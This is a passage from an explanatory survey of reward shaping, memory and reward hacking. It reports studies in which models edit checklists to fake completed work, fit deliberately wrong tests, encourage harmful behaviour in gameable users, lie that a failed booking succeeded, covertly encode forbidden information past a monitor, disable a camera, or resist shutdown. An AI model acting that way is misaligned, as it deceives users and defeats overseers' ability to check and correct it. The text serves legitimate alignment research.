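Their remedy, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the bonuses as usual and subtracts them all on the last step. For a bonus F received k steps before the last, it deducts F/γᵏ, which cancels the bonus exactly after discounting. With γ = 0.995, a bonus of 0.025 on the first of 100 steps leads to a deduction of 0.041 on the last.

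This is a version of the potential that stopped the bicycle from circling. Let U(t) be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t onwards. The bonus at step t equals U(t) − γU(t+1), which is the change in a potential of −U. Each bonus already supplies the right difference, so the software doesn't need to calculate U in advance, and only the last step needs a correction. From any point in the run, future bonuses cancel against their own deductions, leaving only the deductions for past bonuses. Later actions can't change those, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

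The proof requires that runs end and that a bonus doesn't depend on later actions. Most exploration bonuses meet the second condition. An exception is empowerment, which rewards the agent for being in states where its future actions have a lot of influence.

The policy doesn't need to remember the pending deduction to act optimally. But if the agent fully anticipated the deduction, the bonuses would give it no reason to explore. Forbes and colleagues rely on the agent being slow to learn about a loss that comes so late. In the meantime, the agent may learn that states near the end of a run are bad. A normalised version reduces this problem by first subtracting the average bonus from each bonus.

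Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, also tried subtracting each bonus a fixed number of steps after the agent receives it, or at the end of the run if that comes first. The table gives the average run length on DoorKey after training and, in brackets, the number of training steps needed, in millions.

| Bonus | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
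|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 (2.95) | did not converge |
| Count bonus | 37.3 (1.46) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| PBIM | 37.1 (2.29) | did not converge |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |
| Deducted after 10 steps, normalised | 36.8 (1.85) | 38.0 (1.19) |

The ordinary bonus did the most harm in the setting where the agent benefits from waiting. Normalised PBIM shortened the runs there, but they were still much longer than with a ten-step delay. When the deductions came at the end of the run, the agent may not have learned that the bonuses were worthless. Each result appears to come from one training run with 16 parallel copies of the game, so small differences mean little.

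The second test, Cliff Walking, is a small grid where the shortest route to the goal runs beside a cliff. The agent doesn't need a bonus to solve it, so Forbes and colleagues tested whether a bonus would distract it. They used random network distillation (RND), a lifetime bonus that is high where one network still predicts another network's output badly, and deliberately kept the bonus from fading.

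In the first paper, neither agents with RND nor agents with unnormalised PBIM reached the goal within 4,000 runs. Agents with normalised PBIM earned as much of the task's own reward as agents trained without a bonus. In the extended paper, which cut back random moves much sooner, agents with RND learned to reach the goal but needed about 4,000 runs to match the others. Agents without a bonus found the best route in about 500 runs. Only those agents and the two versions with a one-step delay took that route in all ten final policies. The harm from RND therefore seems to depend partly on the training schedule.

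Longer games are a bigger problem for PBIM. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step run requires a final deduction of about 23,000. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. None did better than RND alone. Their replacement, ADOPS, outperformed RND. It changes a bonus only when the bonus would alter which actions are best. The ideal version uses the true value of each action, but in practice the agent has to estimate it.

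### The same bonus with different memories

Forbes's DoorKey agents all had a recurrent memory, so those experiments don't show how much a bonus depends on memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* tests two bonuses with five kinds of memory and with a memoryless policy, using ten training runs for each combination. One bonus, E3B, rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode, which on a grid works much like an episodic visit count. The other, NovelD, rewards an increase in lifetime novelty, but only on the first visit in an episode.

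In MysteryPath, the agent has to find an invisible path, and each wrong step sends it back to the start. The path stays the same during the run, so the agent can succeed by remembering which steps were safe. In MemoryS13, the agent has to look at an object and later choose the matching one at a junction, where guessing succeeds half the time. The table gives success rates without a bonus and with E3B.

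| Memory | MysteryPath | MemoryS13 |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% → 18% | 50% → 92% |
| LSTM | 14% → 17% | 50% → 98% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% → 34% | 86% → 76% |
| RetNet | 16% → 56% | 49% → 91% |
| GatedDeltaNet | 17% → 63% | 76% → 97% |
| None | 6% → 0% | 35% → 50% |

In MysteryPath, the bonus helped most when the network could retain a long path. In MemoryS13, the agent has to remember only which object it saw, and the bonus mainly got it to look at the object. Mamba-2's decline in MemoryS13 is within the noise. The memoryless policy never did better than guessing in MemoryS13, and the bonus made it worse in MysteryPath.

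In a third task, the agent sees ten symbols and has to repeat them in reverse order. Its actions can't affect which symbols it sees, so there is nothing to explore, and neither bonus made a substantial difference.

When the researchers then changed the task reward in MysteryPath to give 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, RetNet succeeded 75 per cent of the time without a bonus and 61 per cent with E3B. E3B also lowered the success rate of three of the other four kinds of memory. NovelD did less harm, and it raised GatedDeltaNet's success rate from 67 to 82 per cent.

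Another version gave the agent a reward of about 0.0008 each time it re-entered a known tile. Collecting this reward forever would earn at most 0.16, while success earns 1, but the success rate without an exploration bonus still fell to between 2 and 7 per cent for every kind of memory. The agents earned less than they could have, so this isn't reward exploitation in the earlier sense. Adding the E3B bonus brought the success rate back up to 55 per cent for RetNet and 62 per cent for GatedDeltaNet.

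A small penalty for each step off the path had an even stronger effect. The penalty doesn't change the best policy, which avoids such steps anyway, but without a bonus the agents stayed on known safe tiles and none found the goal. Both bonuses got them exploring again, although NovelD's bonus was only about a third the size of the penalty.

The size of the bonus still matters. When E3B's bonus was about three times as large in the original MysteryPath task, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet had no success after 5 million steps, though each was tried only once at that size.

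## When context helps a model exploit its reward

In the corridor, memory didn't raise the best return when K gave a reward on every entry. But that result compares the best policies and doesn't cover how an agent finds them. A language model that makes several attempts at a task often doesn't know how the scoring works. If its input includes earlier attempts and their scores, it can find weaknesses in the scoring and adjust its next attempt without further training. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. In effect, the scoring rule is a hidden part of the state, and each score gives the model some information about it.

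### Learning an exploit from earlier scores

McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this effect with four OpenAI models in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. In their main task, the model had a checklist of research work it hadn't completed, and it could reach the required score only by editing the checklist to make the work look complete. After each failed attempt, the model received its score and a prompt to reflect on how to improve, then tried again with all of this still in its input.

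The smallest model, gpt-4o-mini, never edited the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but it edited it in 2 per cent of 512 sequences of attempts. For the other three models, the rate rose from just above zero to as much as 97 per cent. Having more attempts doesn't explain the increase. Given its 10,000 failures, gpt-4o-mini's chance of editing the checklist in a single attempt was probably below 0.03 per cent, so ten independent attempts would produce an edit at most 0.3 per cent of the time.

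The experiment doesn't separate the effect of seeing earlier scores from the effect of the instruction to reflect. Because honest work couldn't reach the required score, the rates measure how often a model finds the exploit, not how often it would prefer the exploit to an honest solution.

McKee-Reid and colleagues also trained gpt-4o-mini on the successful attempts, moving through a series of exploitable tasks. In two of three training runs with reflection, the model later edited its own reward function in a task it hadn't trained on, though only rarely. This never happened in the three runs that used single attempts, but two of them stopped early because they produced too few successes, so only one reached the final test.

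### A judge that remembers earlier drafts

The history can also be in the reward. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one language model as both the author and the judge of college application essays. The author revised each essay five times, guided by the judge's comments and scores from 1 to 10. Three people also rated each version, and no rater saw more than one version of the same essay.

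When GPT-3.5 played both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, and they stayed high at the last revision while the human ratings fell. Another copy of the judge, which received one essay at a time without the earlier dialogue, gave scores close to the human ones, so its scores were the more accurate reward.

The exploit depended on whether the author and the judge received the same history. Pan and colleagues gave each either one or three previous rounds. When both received the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human ratings, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant, although 23 essays may be too few to detect a small one.

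Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared dialogue history leads the author and the judge to misread the scoring guide in the same way. If so, the misreading must depend on that history, because the same judge rated the same essays sensibly without it.

### Incorrect tests for correct programs

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study models that write a program, see a test it failed, and revise it. Each problem has four public tests, which supply this feedback, and further hidden tests, which determine whether the program is correct. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, making both wrong, and left the hidden tests unchanged.

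In one example, the task was to recognise prime numbers. After feedback from incorrect tests, the program classified 2 as not prime and 0 as prime.

The table gives the share of correct programs on 184 problems, with 16 sequences of attempts per problem. COBALT is the researchers' own training method, and R1-Distill 8B and Qwen3 8B are small open models.

| Model | First program | After 1 revision | After 8 revisions |
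|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3 8B with COBALT | 47.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3 8B with COBALT and some incorrect tests in training | 47.7% | 50.6% | 50.5% |

GPT-5 often changed its program to fit an incorrect test and changed it back when a correct test appeared, while Claude's errors accumulated. When the tests were correct, Claude's accuracy kept improving over the revisions, so its errors accumulated because of the incorrect feedback rather than revision itself.

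Chen and colleagues count a revision as reward hacking if the new program passes all the correct public tests and an incorrect test that the previous program failed. They sort these revisions into three main groups. Some programs hard-code the wrong answer, some add a more general rule that fits it, and some solve a different problem. For most models, 40 to 70 per cent of these revisions fell into the last group.

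Hard-coding a wrong answer clearly exploits the visible tests. A model that reinterprets the problem may instead have relied on bad information, as a human programmer might when a client supplies a surprising example. The count includes both behaviors.

Training increased the number of such revisions from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 8B, and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill 8B. A model that programs better passes the correct public tests more often, so it has more opportunities to meet the definition, but Qwen's accuracy on first programs rose only from 38.7 to 47.0 per cent. Hard-coding grew most, from 73 cases to 435.

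The researchers then added examples with incorrect feedback to the training data while still basing the reward on correct tests. This rewarded a model for keeping a correct program when a test wrongly rejected it. The count fell to 85 for Qwen and 119 for R1-Distill. The protection lasted longer for Qwen than for R1-Distill, whose accuracy was below its starting level from the fifth revision onwards. Training had used at most three rounds. On a separate benchmark with correct tests, Qwen's accuracy fell slightly, from 38.0 to 37.4 per cent, perhaps because it now accepted too little feedback.

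COBALT's own reward also uses history in a way that limits exploitation. It includes 0.1 times the difference between the new program's pass rate and the best pass rate so far. If a model takes a program that passes 80 per cent of the tests, breaks it so that it passes only 40 per cent, and then restores it to 80 per cent, this term gives −0.04 for the damage and nothing for the repair.

### Do more capable models exploit more?

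The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) states that more capable agents are better at finding subtle flaws in their rewards. The checklist experiment supports this, since more capable models found the exploit more often and after fewer attempts, although McKee-Reid and colleagues ran only 32 sequences for each of the two o1 models.

The essay experiment had the opposite result. GPT-4's scores were less inflated than GPT-3.5's, and the human ratings of its later drafts improved. But GPT-4 also judged its own essays, so the judge was more capable as well as the author. In the checklist task, the scoring stayed the same as the models improved. The two results are compatible if exploitation depends on how capable the model is compared with whatever scores it.

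The programming results show no steady trend either. After eight revisions, GPT-5 had lost 5 per cent of its initial accuracy and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lost 26 per cent, while the two small models without COBALT training had lost 10 and 17 per cent. A more capable model may be better at fitting a wrong test but also at recognising that it is wrong.

### Users whose approval can be gamed

Context can also indicate who is rating a model's responses. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users discuss a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. "Gameable" users approve when the model encourages them, while the others give feedback that favours appropriate advice. The model's input includes background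 suggesting that the user either depends on the chatbot or makes independent decisions.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave normally with the rest. A simplified version shows why the background information matters, with gameable users giving a reward of 1 for encouragement and 0 for sound advice, and all other users doing the opposite.

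| Policy | Average feedback | Users who receive sound advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 | 100% |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 | 0% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 1.00 | 98% |

A policy without information that distinguishes users has to treat them all alike, so it gets the most reward by giving everyone sound advice. With that information, it can get slightly more reward by targeting the minority of users whose feedback can be gamed. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, though it can get some if the annotator also takes part in the conversation.

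Removing explicit labels wouldn't be enough to prevent this effect. Williams and colleagues still found it when the background didn't describe gameable users as gullible, because the model could learn from other differences between users.

In another setting, the model tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error and tends to give negative feedback if the model mentions it, so the model learned to claim that the booking succeeded. The policy's history includes the failure, but the reward doesn't account for it. Showing users the error before they give feedback would remove this particular advantage.

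Williams and colleagues tried two remedies during training:

- They mixed in standard safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total. This hardly reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which could mislead a developer.
- They used another language model to filter out harmful conversations. This helped in some settings. In the booking task it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

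Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the targeting. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original, presumably because the tests lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour. Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably reveal the targeting either, because the model usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour increased in those models too. All the feedback in these experiments came from simulated users. They point to a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism but not the specific claim that models learn to target a small minority of users.

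### A reward that requires forgetting

Some rewards work as intended only if the agent can't remember its earlier choices. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) propose such a reward for training agents that don't resist shutdown. They want an agent to pursue its goal well for however long it runs, but to have no preference about how long that is. They define preferences by behaviour, so an agent has no preference between two run lengths if it chooses between them at random.

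They test the idea on small grids with coins to collect and a button that delays shutdown. The agent plays a series of runs in the same grid. In run i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, and k is the number of lengths available. The last term, m, is the highest total the agent could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage a longer run would have just because it offers more coins.

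With two lengths, the exponent of λ is half of the number of times the agent has already chosen this length minus the number of times it has chosen the other. Suppose λ = 0.9, the first run was short, and the agent always collects as much as it can. The agent then earns 0.9^0.5 = 0.95 for a second short run and 0.9^(−0.5) = 1.05 for a long one.

Thornley and colleagues prove that a policy maximises this reward only if it chooses each length with equal probability and collects the most it can at each length. The proof relies on the agent being unable to tell the runs in a series apart. In their grids, the agent observes its position, the remaining coins and whether the button is still there, so it can tell some of what it has done in the current run but nothing about earlier runs.

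In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train neural networks with the same reward and state explicitly that the designer must prevent the agent from "observing (or remembering)" the lengths it chose before. Their grid agents also see the starting layout and the time left in the current run, which don't reveal past choices.

An agent that remembered its earlier runs would not need to make random choices. The table shows the formula's results over 32 runs with λ = 0.9, the values that Cullen and colleagues used, for an agent that collects as much as it can in every run.

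| Plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same length | 15.88 |
| Random, with equal probability | 32.70 |
| Alternate short and long | 32.87 |
| 16 short runs, then 16 long | 36.88 |
| 21 short runs, then 11 long | 38.95 |

Alternating between short and long runs earns the agent slightly more than choosing at random, but grouping runs of the same length earns it much more. Each short run lowers the reward for further short runs and raises the reward for long ones, so the agent can build up a large bonus and collect it later. After 16 short runs, a long run earns 2.32 and a short one 0.43. The agent then earns more by delaying shutdown, even if it collects only a fifth of the available coins, so the reward creates the kind of preference that training was meant to remove.

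The agent could follow any plan in the table using a counter that shows the number of the current run, without remembering what it chose before.

In the corridor, an agent lost reward because it couldn't tell two situations apart and had to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues deliberately give their agent the same limitation because they want it to choose at random.

The method works fairly well for agents without memory between runs. Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is at most 1 bit for two lengths. On new grids, agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77. An agent that chooses one length 79 per cent of the time would score 0.75. A language model that chose between written options scored 0.96. The grid agents also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length than agents trained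 on coin values alone, by 11 and 18 per cent.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that this performance measure is relative to the run's length. An agent can therefore score well while collecting fewer coins overall than one that always presses the button.

Thornley and colleagues argue that, under further plausible conditions, an agent without preferences between lengths will never give anything up to change the chance of an earlier or later shutdown. This is their reply to the worry that an agent that chooses at random in training could also resist shutdown at random in use. *Towards shutdownable agents* reports a later test of this with language models. Before training, Qwen gave something up to influence its shutdown with an average probability of 0.62, and Llama with one of 0.42. Training roughly halved both, to 0.30 and 0.23, which is still well above zero.

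### Is the reward alone at fault?

All this evidence could mean that the rewards were faulty and memory only exposed the faults. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that reward hacking is a structural consequence of optimising proxy objectives with capable models, not a product of particular training choices. This explanation fits the checklist task. If the scoring checked the research itself, the model would gain nothing by editing the checklist, and a record of earlier attempts would help it do the research.

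It fits the simulated users less well, because their feedback is equally flawed whether or not the model knows who they are. In the simplified example, suppose the true reward is the share of users who receive sound advice. If the model can't tell users apart, giving sound advice more often raises both the true reward and average feedback, so the pair isn't hackable in Skalse's sense. If the model can tell them apart, switching from sound advice for everyone to targeting raises average feedback from 0.98 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.98. Information about the user makes new policies possible, and a reward that was safe for the original policies may not be safe for the new ones.

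Even a better formula could not fully fix Thornley's reward for an agent that remembers everything. When the agent's state includes all the history that the reward depends on, some deterministic policy is always optimal, by the same theory that applied to the corridor. So no reward based on the agent's behaviour can make random choice strictly better than every deterministic policy. The designer would have to limit the agent's memory or directly reward randomness in the policy during training.

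With the essay judge, the reward itself was faulty because the judge could see the earlier dialogue. The same model gave more accurate scores without that dialogue.

In the programming experiment, Qwen was much less likely to follow the incorrect tests after the additional training, even though they were still there. This suggests that when designers can't correct the unreliable feedback they expect a model to receive, they can make the model less likely to follow it by including such feedback in training, provided that the training reward comes from a more reliable source.

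## Exploits that take many steps, and training that looks one step ahead

In the exploits described so far, agents mostly collected small rewards repeatedly or found a weakness that already existed. An agent can also create a weakness, with an early action that earns little but makes a later reward easy to collect. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking and defines it as an undesired strategy with a high return that needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

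Developers usually deal with exploits by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward. This fails if an exploit's early step looks harmless or damages what they use to judge the later one. The paper's method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), stops rewarding the early step for what it makes possible later, so developers don't have to recognise the exploit.

### The two objectives

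In state sₜ, ordinary training favours the action a that maximises the expected value of

r(sₜ, a) + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

MONA favours the action that maximises

r(sₜ, a) + A(sₜ, a).

A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or a model, but it must make the estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose a model writes tests for a programming problem, and a judge gives them a small score, which serves as the approval. The model then writes code and earns a reward equal to the fraction of those tests the code passes. With illustrative numbers and no discounting, the first action, writing the tests, is worth the following:

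| First action | Judge's score | Later reward for code | Ordinary objective | MONA objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Easy tests | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training reinforces easy tests, even though the judge rates thorough ones slightly higher. MONA reinforces thorough tests, then trains the code-writing step separately on the code's reward. The software does this by splitting each run into one-step runs before it updates the policy.

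### Remembering the past and optimising over the future

Under MONA, the policy and the overseer can both use the full history. In the example, the policy reads the tests before it writes the code. MONA removes only the link from later rewards back to earlier actions.

*MONA*, a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah about the paper, describes two ways an agent can learn to prepare for the future. In the first, which is the only one the MONA method keeps, the agent's reward for an action includes somebody's judgement of the consequences. In the second, training adds up the rewards that actually follow the action.

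In the corridor, suppose G gives a reward only after a visit to K, and let the approval of a step be the discounted return an overseer would get by taking over after it and following the intended route. Stepping left at the start now has an approval of 4.51, while stepping right ends the run with 0. After the visit to K, stepping right earns 5 and stepping left is still worth 4.51. The agent can therefore learn the whole route with a one-step horizon, though it still needs the bit for K.

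However, this version of MONA doesn't stop the agent from shuttling if K gives a reward of 1 on every entry. Each step left from M earns 1 immediately and has an approval of 4.51, because the overseer could still go back and finish. On every visit to M, this total of 5.51 is more than the 5 for stepping right, so the agent never reaches the goal. A short horizon can't remove an exploit if each round looks worthwhile on its own. Giving the reward for K only once removes it, because a second trip is then worth 4.51, which is less than 5.

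### Code with self-written tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. They used the same per-step reward in ordinary training and MONA to isolate the effect of the horizon.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a short Python problem and then wrote the code. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but wasn't told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was the fraction of tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The model was already good at such problems, so the prompts told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

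The test score added at most about 0.1 to the reward, so making the code 50 characters shorter gained as much as a perfect set of tests.

The researchers trained ten models with each method. The models given ordinary training earned a higher reward, but their code did worse on separate tests that they hadn't written. After 300 to 400 training steps, both groups wrote better code than at the start, although the ordinarily trained models were already writing narrower tests. After about 500 steps, the ordinarily trained models repeated one trivial test and wrote code that passed it without solving the problem. The MONA models' code kept improving. They also tried easy tests during training, but MONA didn't reinforce them.

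In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, why MONA wouldn't produce easy tests anyway, since they are correct and short and a judge that scores only correctness should score them just as highly. Lindner replied that the model doesn't tend to write such tests at the start and that training wouldn't push it towards them. He also thinks the judge scored broader tests somewhat higher despite its instructions, and that this was probably the main reason for the result. The team didn't test a judge that scored correctness alone.

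So the experiment supports MONA when the judge rates the preparatory step at least slightly worse than an honest one. Lindner considers such a judge realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests odd. If the judge rates the two steps equally, the outcome depends on what the model tends to do before training.

MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into one step. Some models wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code, rather than MONA's one-step horizon, removed the incentive to do this.

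### Loan decisions

In the second setting, the model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The designers didn't want the model to use the applicant's nationality, so a second model read the summary and subtracted up to 1 from the reward for any reference to it.

They built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

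0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

Across five training runs, ordinarily trained models exceeded this limit and scored close to perfect, while MONA models stayed near 0.4. Both avoided almost all penalties from the monitor. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application and kept the original correct answer. The ordinarily trained models' score fell sharply, while the MONA models' score hardly changed. The ordinarily trained models had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, without mentioning it.

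In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty for mentioning nationality, which rewarded the model for mentioning it. Ordinary training still produced summaries that conveyed nationality indirectly, so the penalty wasn't what taught the model to hide it. They suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this tendency shaped what it tried during training.

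They also checked whether the two steps worked together. Early in training, a separate model with no training on the task could exploit the hidden information almost as well as the model being trained, so most of the exploit's success came from the summary alone. Later, the trained model made better decisions from its own summaries than the separate model did, which indicates that it had learned to write and read the summaries as connected steps.

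MONA removes the reward for planting a signal, but not for using one that is already there. Filan pointed out that a summary might reveal nationality by accident, and MONA would then reward the model for using that information in the second step. Lindner agreed that stronger training might have this effect.

### A gridworld with a monitored task

The third setting is a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the run ends when a camera detects this. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. If the agent first disables the monitoring, it can push in both boxes, so an early detour that earns nothing can nearly double its return.

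Here, Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from an expert policy that pushes in one box and stops. Blocking the camera doesn't help this expert, so steps spent on it count as wasted. A step in the wrong direction leaves the expert two steps further from finishing than a step in the right direction, which lowers the approval by 0.02.

With a neural-network policy, ordinary training ended with the exploit in 91.5 per cent of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took these percentages from the data that the original team released, so they confirm that team's analysis but don't come from independent training runs.

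The researchers tested whether the short horizon worked only by keeping the agent from finding the exploit. They started training from a policy that always used the exploit, and MONA replaced the exploit with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it took to learn that behaviour from scratch. The change in incentives was therefore enough on its own to remove the exploit.

They also varied the horizon between 1 and 50 steps and added random noise to the approval. Noise much larger than 0.02 hid the difference between a good and a bad step, so the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. A horizon that was too long brought back the exploit. Some horizons worked even with considerable noise, and Lindner recalls a range of about 5 to 15 steps. The safe range was wider when disabling the camera took more work. A designer who doesn't know the exploit can't calculate where the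 range ends.

Random noise is also a mild test. Lindner expects a systematic bias in the overseer to be more dangerous than noise if it happens to favour preparations for an exploit.

### Good plans that the overseer can't foresee

MONA also removes the incentive for good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The paper's example is "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the top Go player Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see its value in advance would have given it little approval.

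Filan, who follows computer Go, doubts that this is the best example. Commentators found the move strange but didn't dismiss it once they saw it. Some opening moves that programs have introduced are harder to appreciate, though looking about ten moves ahead often makes their value clear. He proposed training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that amateur. Lindner expects such a program could become much better than its overseer, because people can often recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves.

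A theorem in the paper supports part of this view. If the approval is the expected return an expert would get by taking over after the action, the MONA agent's return is at least as high as the expert's from every state. Imitating the expert could only match that return, but the MONA agent can exceed it because at each step it can take the expert's action or one with a higher expected return, and these improvements carry over to the whole run.

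However, the theorem is about return under the written reward, so it guarantees competence rather than safety. In the corridor where K gives a reward on every entry, the overseer earns 5.51 and the MONA agent earns 10.26 by shuttling, which the theorem allows.

Because MONA may reduce performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They preferred better monitoring for those systems, and proposed MONA for more capable ones or for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

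### Approval that depends on outcomes

The protection disappears if the approval itself depends on the later reward. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and they used the resulting reward as the approval. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the model again learned to convey nationality, this time in a way that influenced the fixed copy.

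The approval in the gridworld also came from calculating how a fixed policy would continue, but it worked because the expert there would never finish the exploit. The fixed model in the loan task could finish it without anybody intending that. The paper therefore ranks this kind of approval as less safe than a person's prediction, and ranks approval as safest when it depends on whether the action would help the overseer complete the task. At the other extreme, an overseer who plays out the whole run and passes back the final reward recreates ordinary training.

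Predicting reward more accurately can lead an overseer to approve a step toward an exploit. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how much reward a loan summary will earn. Traders may notice the nationality hidden in the summary and forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it does well. Filan concluded that the danger arises when the overseer foresees the good result but not the bad way of reaching it. An overseer who foresees neither gives the preparatory step no extra approval, and one who foresees both can reject it.

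Lindner agreed but thought this middle case was unlikely when a person imagines the consequences step by step. Filan gave the counterexample of an AI system that sets up a company or another program to pursue a goal. A person may correctly expect this to achieve the goal without being able to picture how.

### Remaining incentives and the choice of horizon

A MONA agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good. In *Arguments Against Myopic Training* (2020), Richard Ngo argued that an overseer who misjudges an imagined future will reward steps towards it, even if training optimizes only one step ahead. Lindner accepted that a policy that exploits such a misjudgement could be optimal, but argued that training is unlikely to produce one because nothing rewards the agent for preparing the deception as such. Filan answered that a slightly misleading action might earn slightly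 more approval, and training could then build on it gradually. Lindner had no general argument against this.

The blog post adds that a model may have goals that differ from its reward, and could take an action now that commits it to a later plan. MONA doesn't reward such planning but doesn't rule it out.

The designer also has to decide what counts as a step. Lindner suggests making each step as long as possible without letting the system cause a catastrophe or set up something irreversible within it. For a research task, this might mean judging an hour's work instead of the result of a whole day. He notes that chatbot training is already similar when people rate single responses. Most current methods that score each step of a model's reasoning, however, still add up the scores.

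A longer horizon usually brings more reward and more risk, but not always. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and earns 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second path, which earns −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first path again. This is one reason Farquhar and colleagues could not prove in general that shortening the horizon prevents a given class of exploits.

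### Replacing the perfect overseer

In the gridworld, approval came from an expert that already knew the intended behaviour. Heath replaced this expert with two small classifiers trained on sampled runs. One estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it belongs to the exploit. The approval is the difference between the two probabilities.

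In the best reported run, the agent never used the exploit but showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. Its average return was −0.363. An agent that pushes in no box for 50 steps gets −0.5, so this agent probably failed to push even one box into the hole in most episodes, which left it little chance to push in two.

Heath gives the same warning. The trials used 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Longer training could make the agent competent or bring the exploit back.

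The classifiers also need examples labelled as exploits, which a designer wouldn't have for an exploit that nobody can recognise. Since they learn from the results of earlier runs, their approval depends partly on outcomes. A closer test of MONA's purpose would train the overseer without any examples of the exploit and continue training the agent until it could do the task. Lindner says he most wants to see a follow-up in a more realistic setting, with an agent that somebody would want to build.

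## How much history a policy needs, and what history cannot repair

In most of the cases so far, the designer could choose whether the reward should depend on history. For some tasks there is no choice, because no memoryless reward can express them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three ways to define a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, each of which must earn more than every policy outside the set
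- an order over policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an order over trajectories of a fixed length

They prove that each kind includes tasks that no memoryless reward over the given states can express.

### A task with two states and two actions

Suppose the environment alternates between two states, L and R, whatever the agent does. In each state the agent chooses action 1 or action 2. Policy 12 chooses action 1 in L and action 2 in R, and the names 11, 21 and 22 follow the same pattern. The designer wants the agent to use a different action in each state, so 12 and 21 are acceptable and 11 and 22 are not.

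A run that starts in L visits L at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and R at the steps between. The returns are therefore

J(12) = [r(L,1) + γr(R,2)]/(1 − γ²)
J(21) = [r(L,2) + γr(R,1)]/(1 − γ²)
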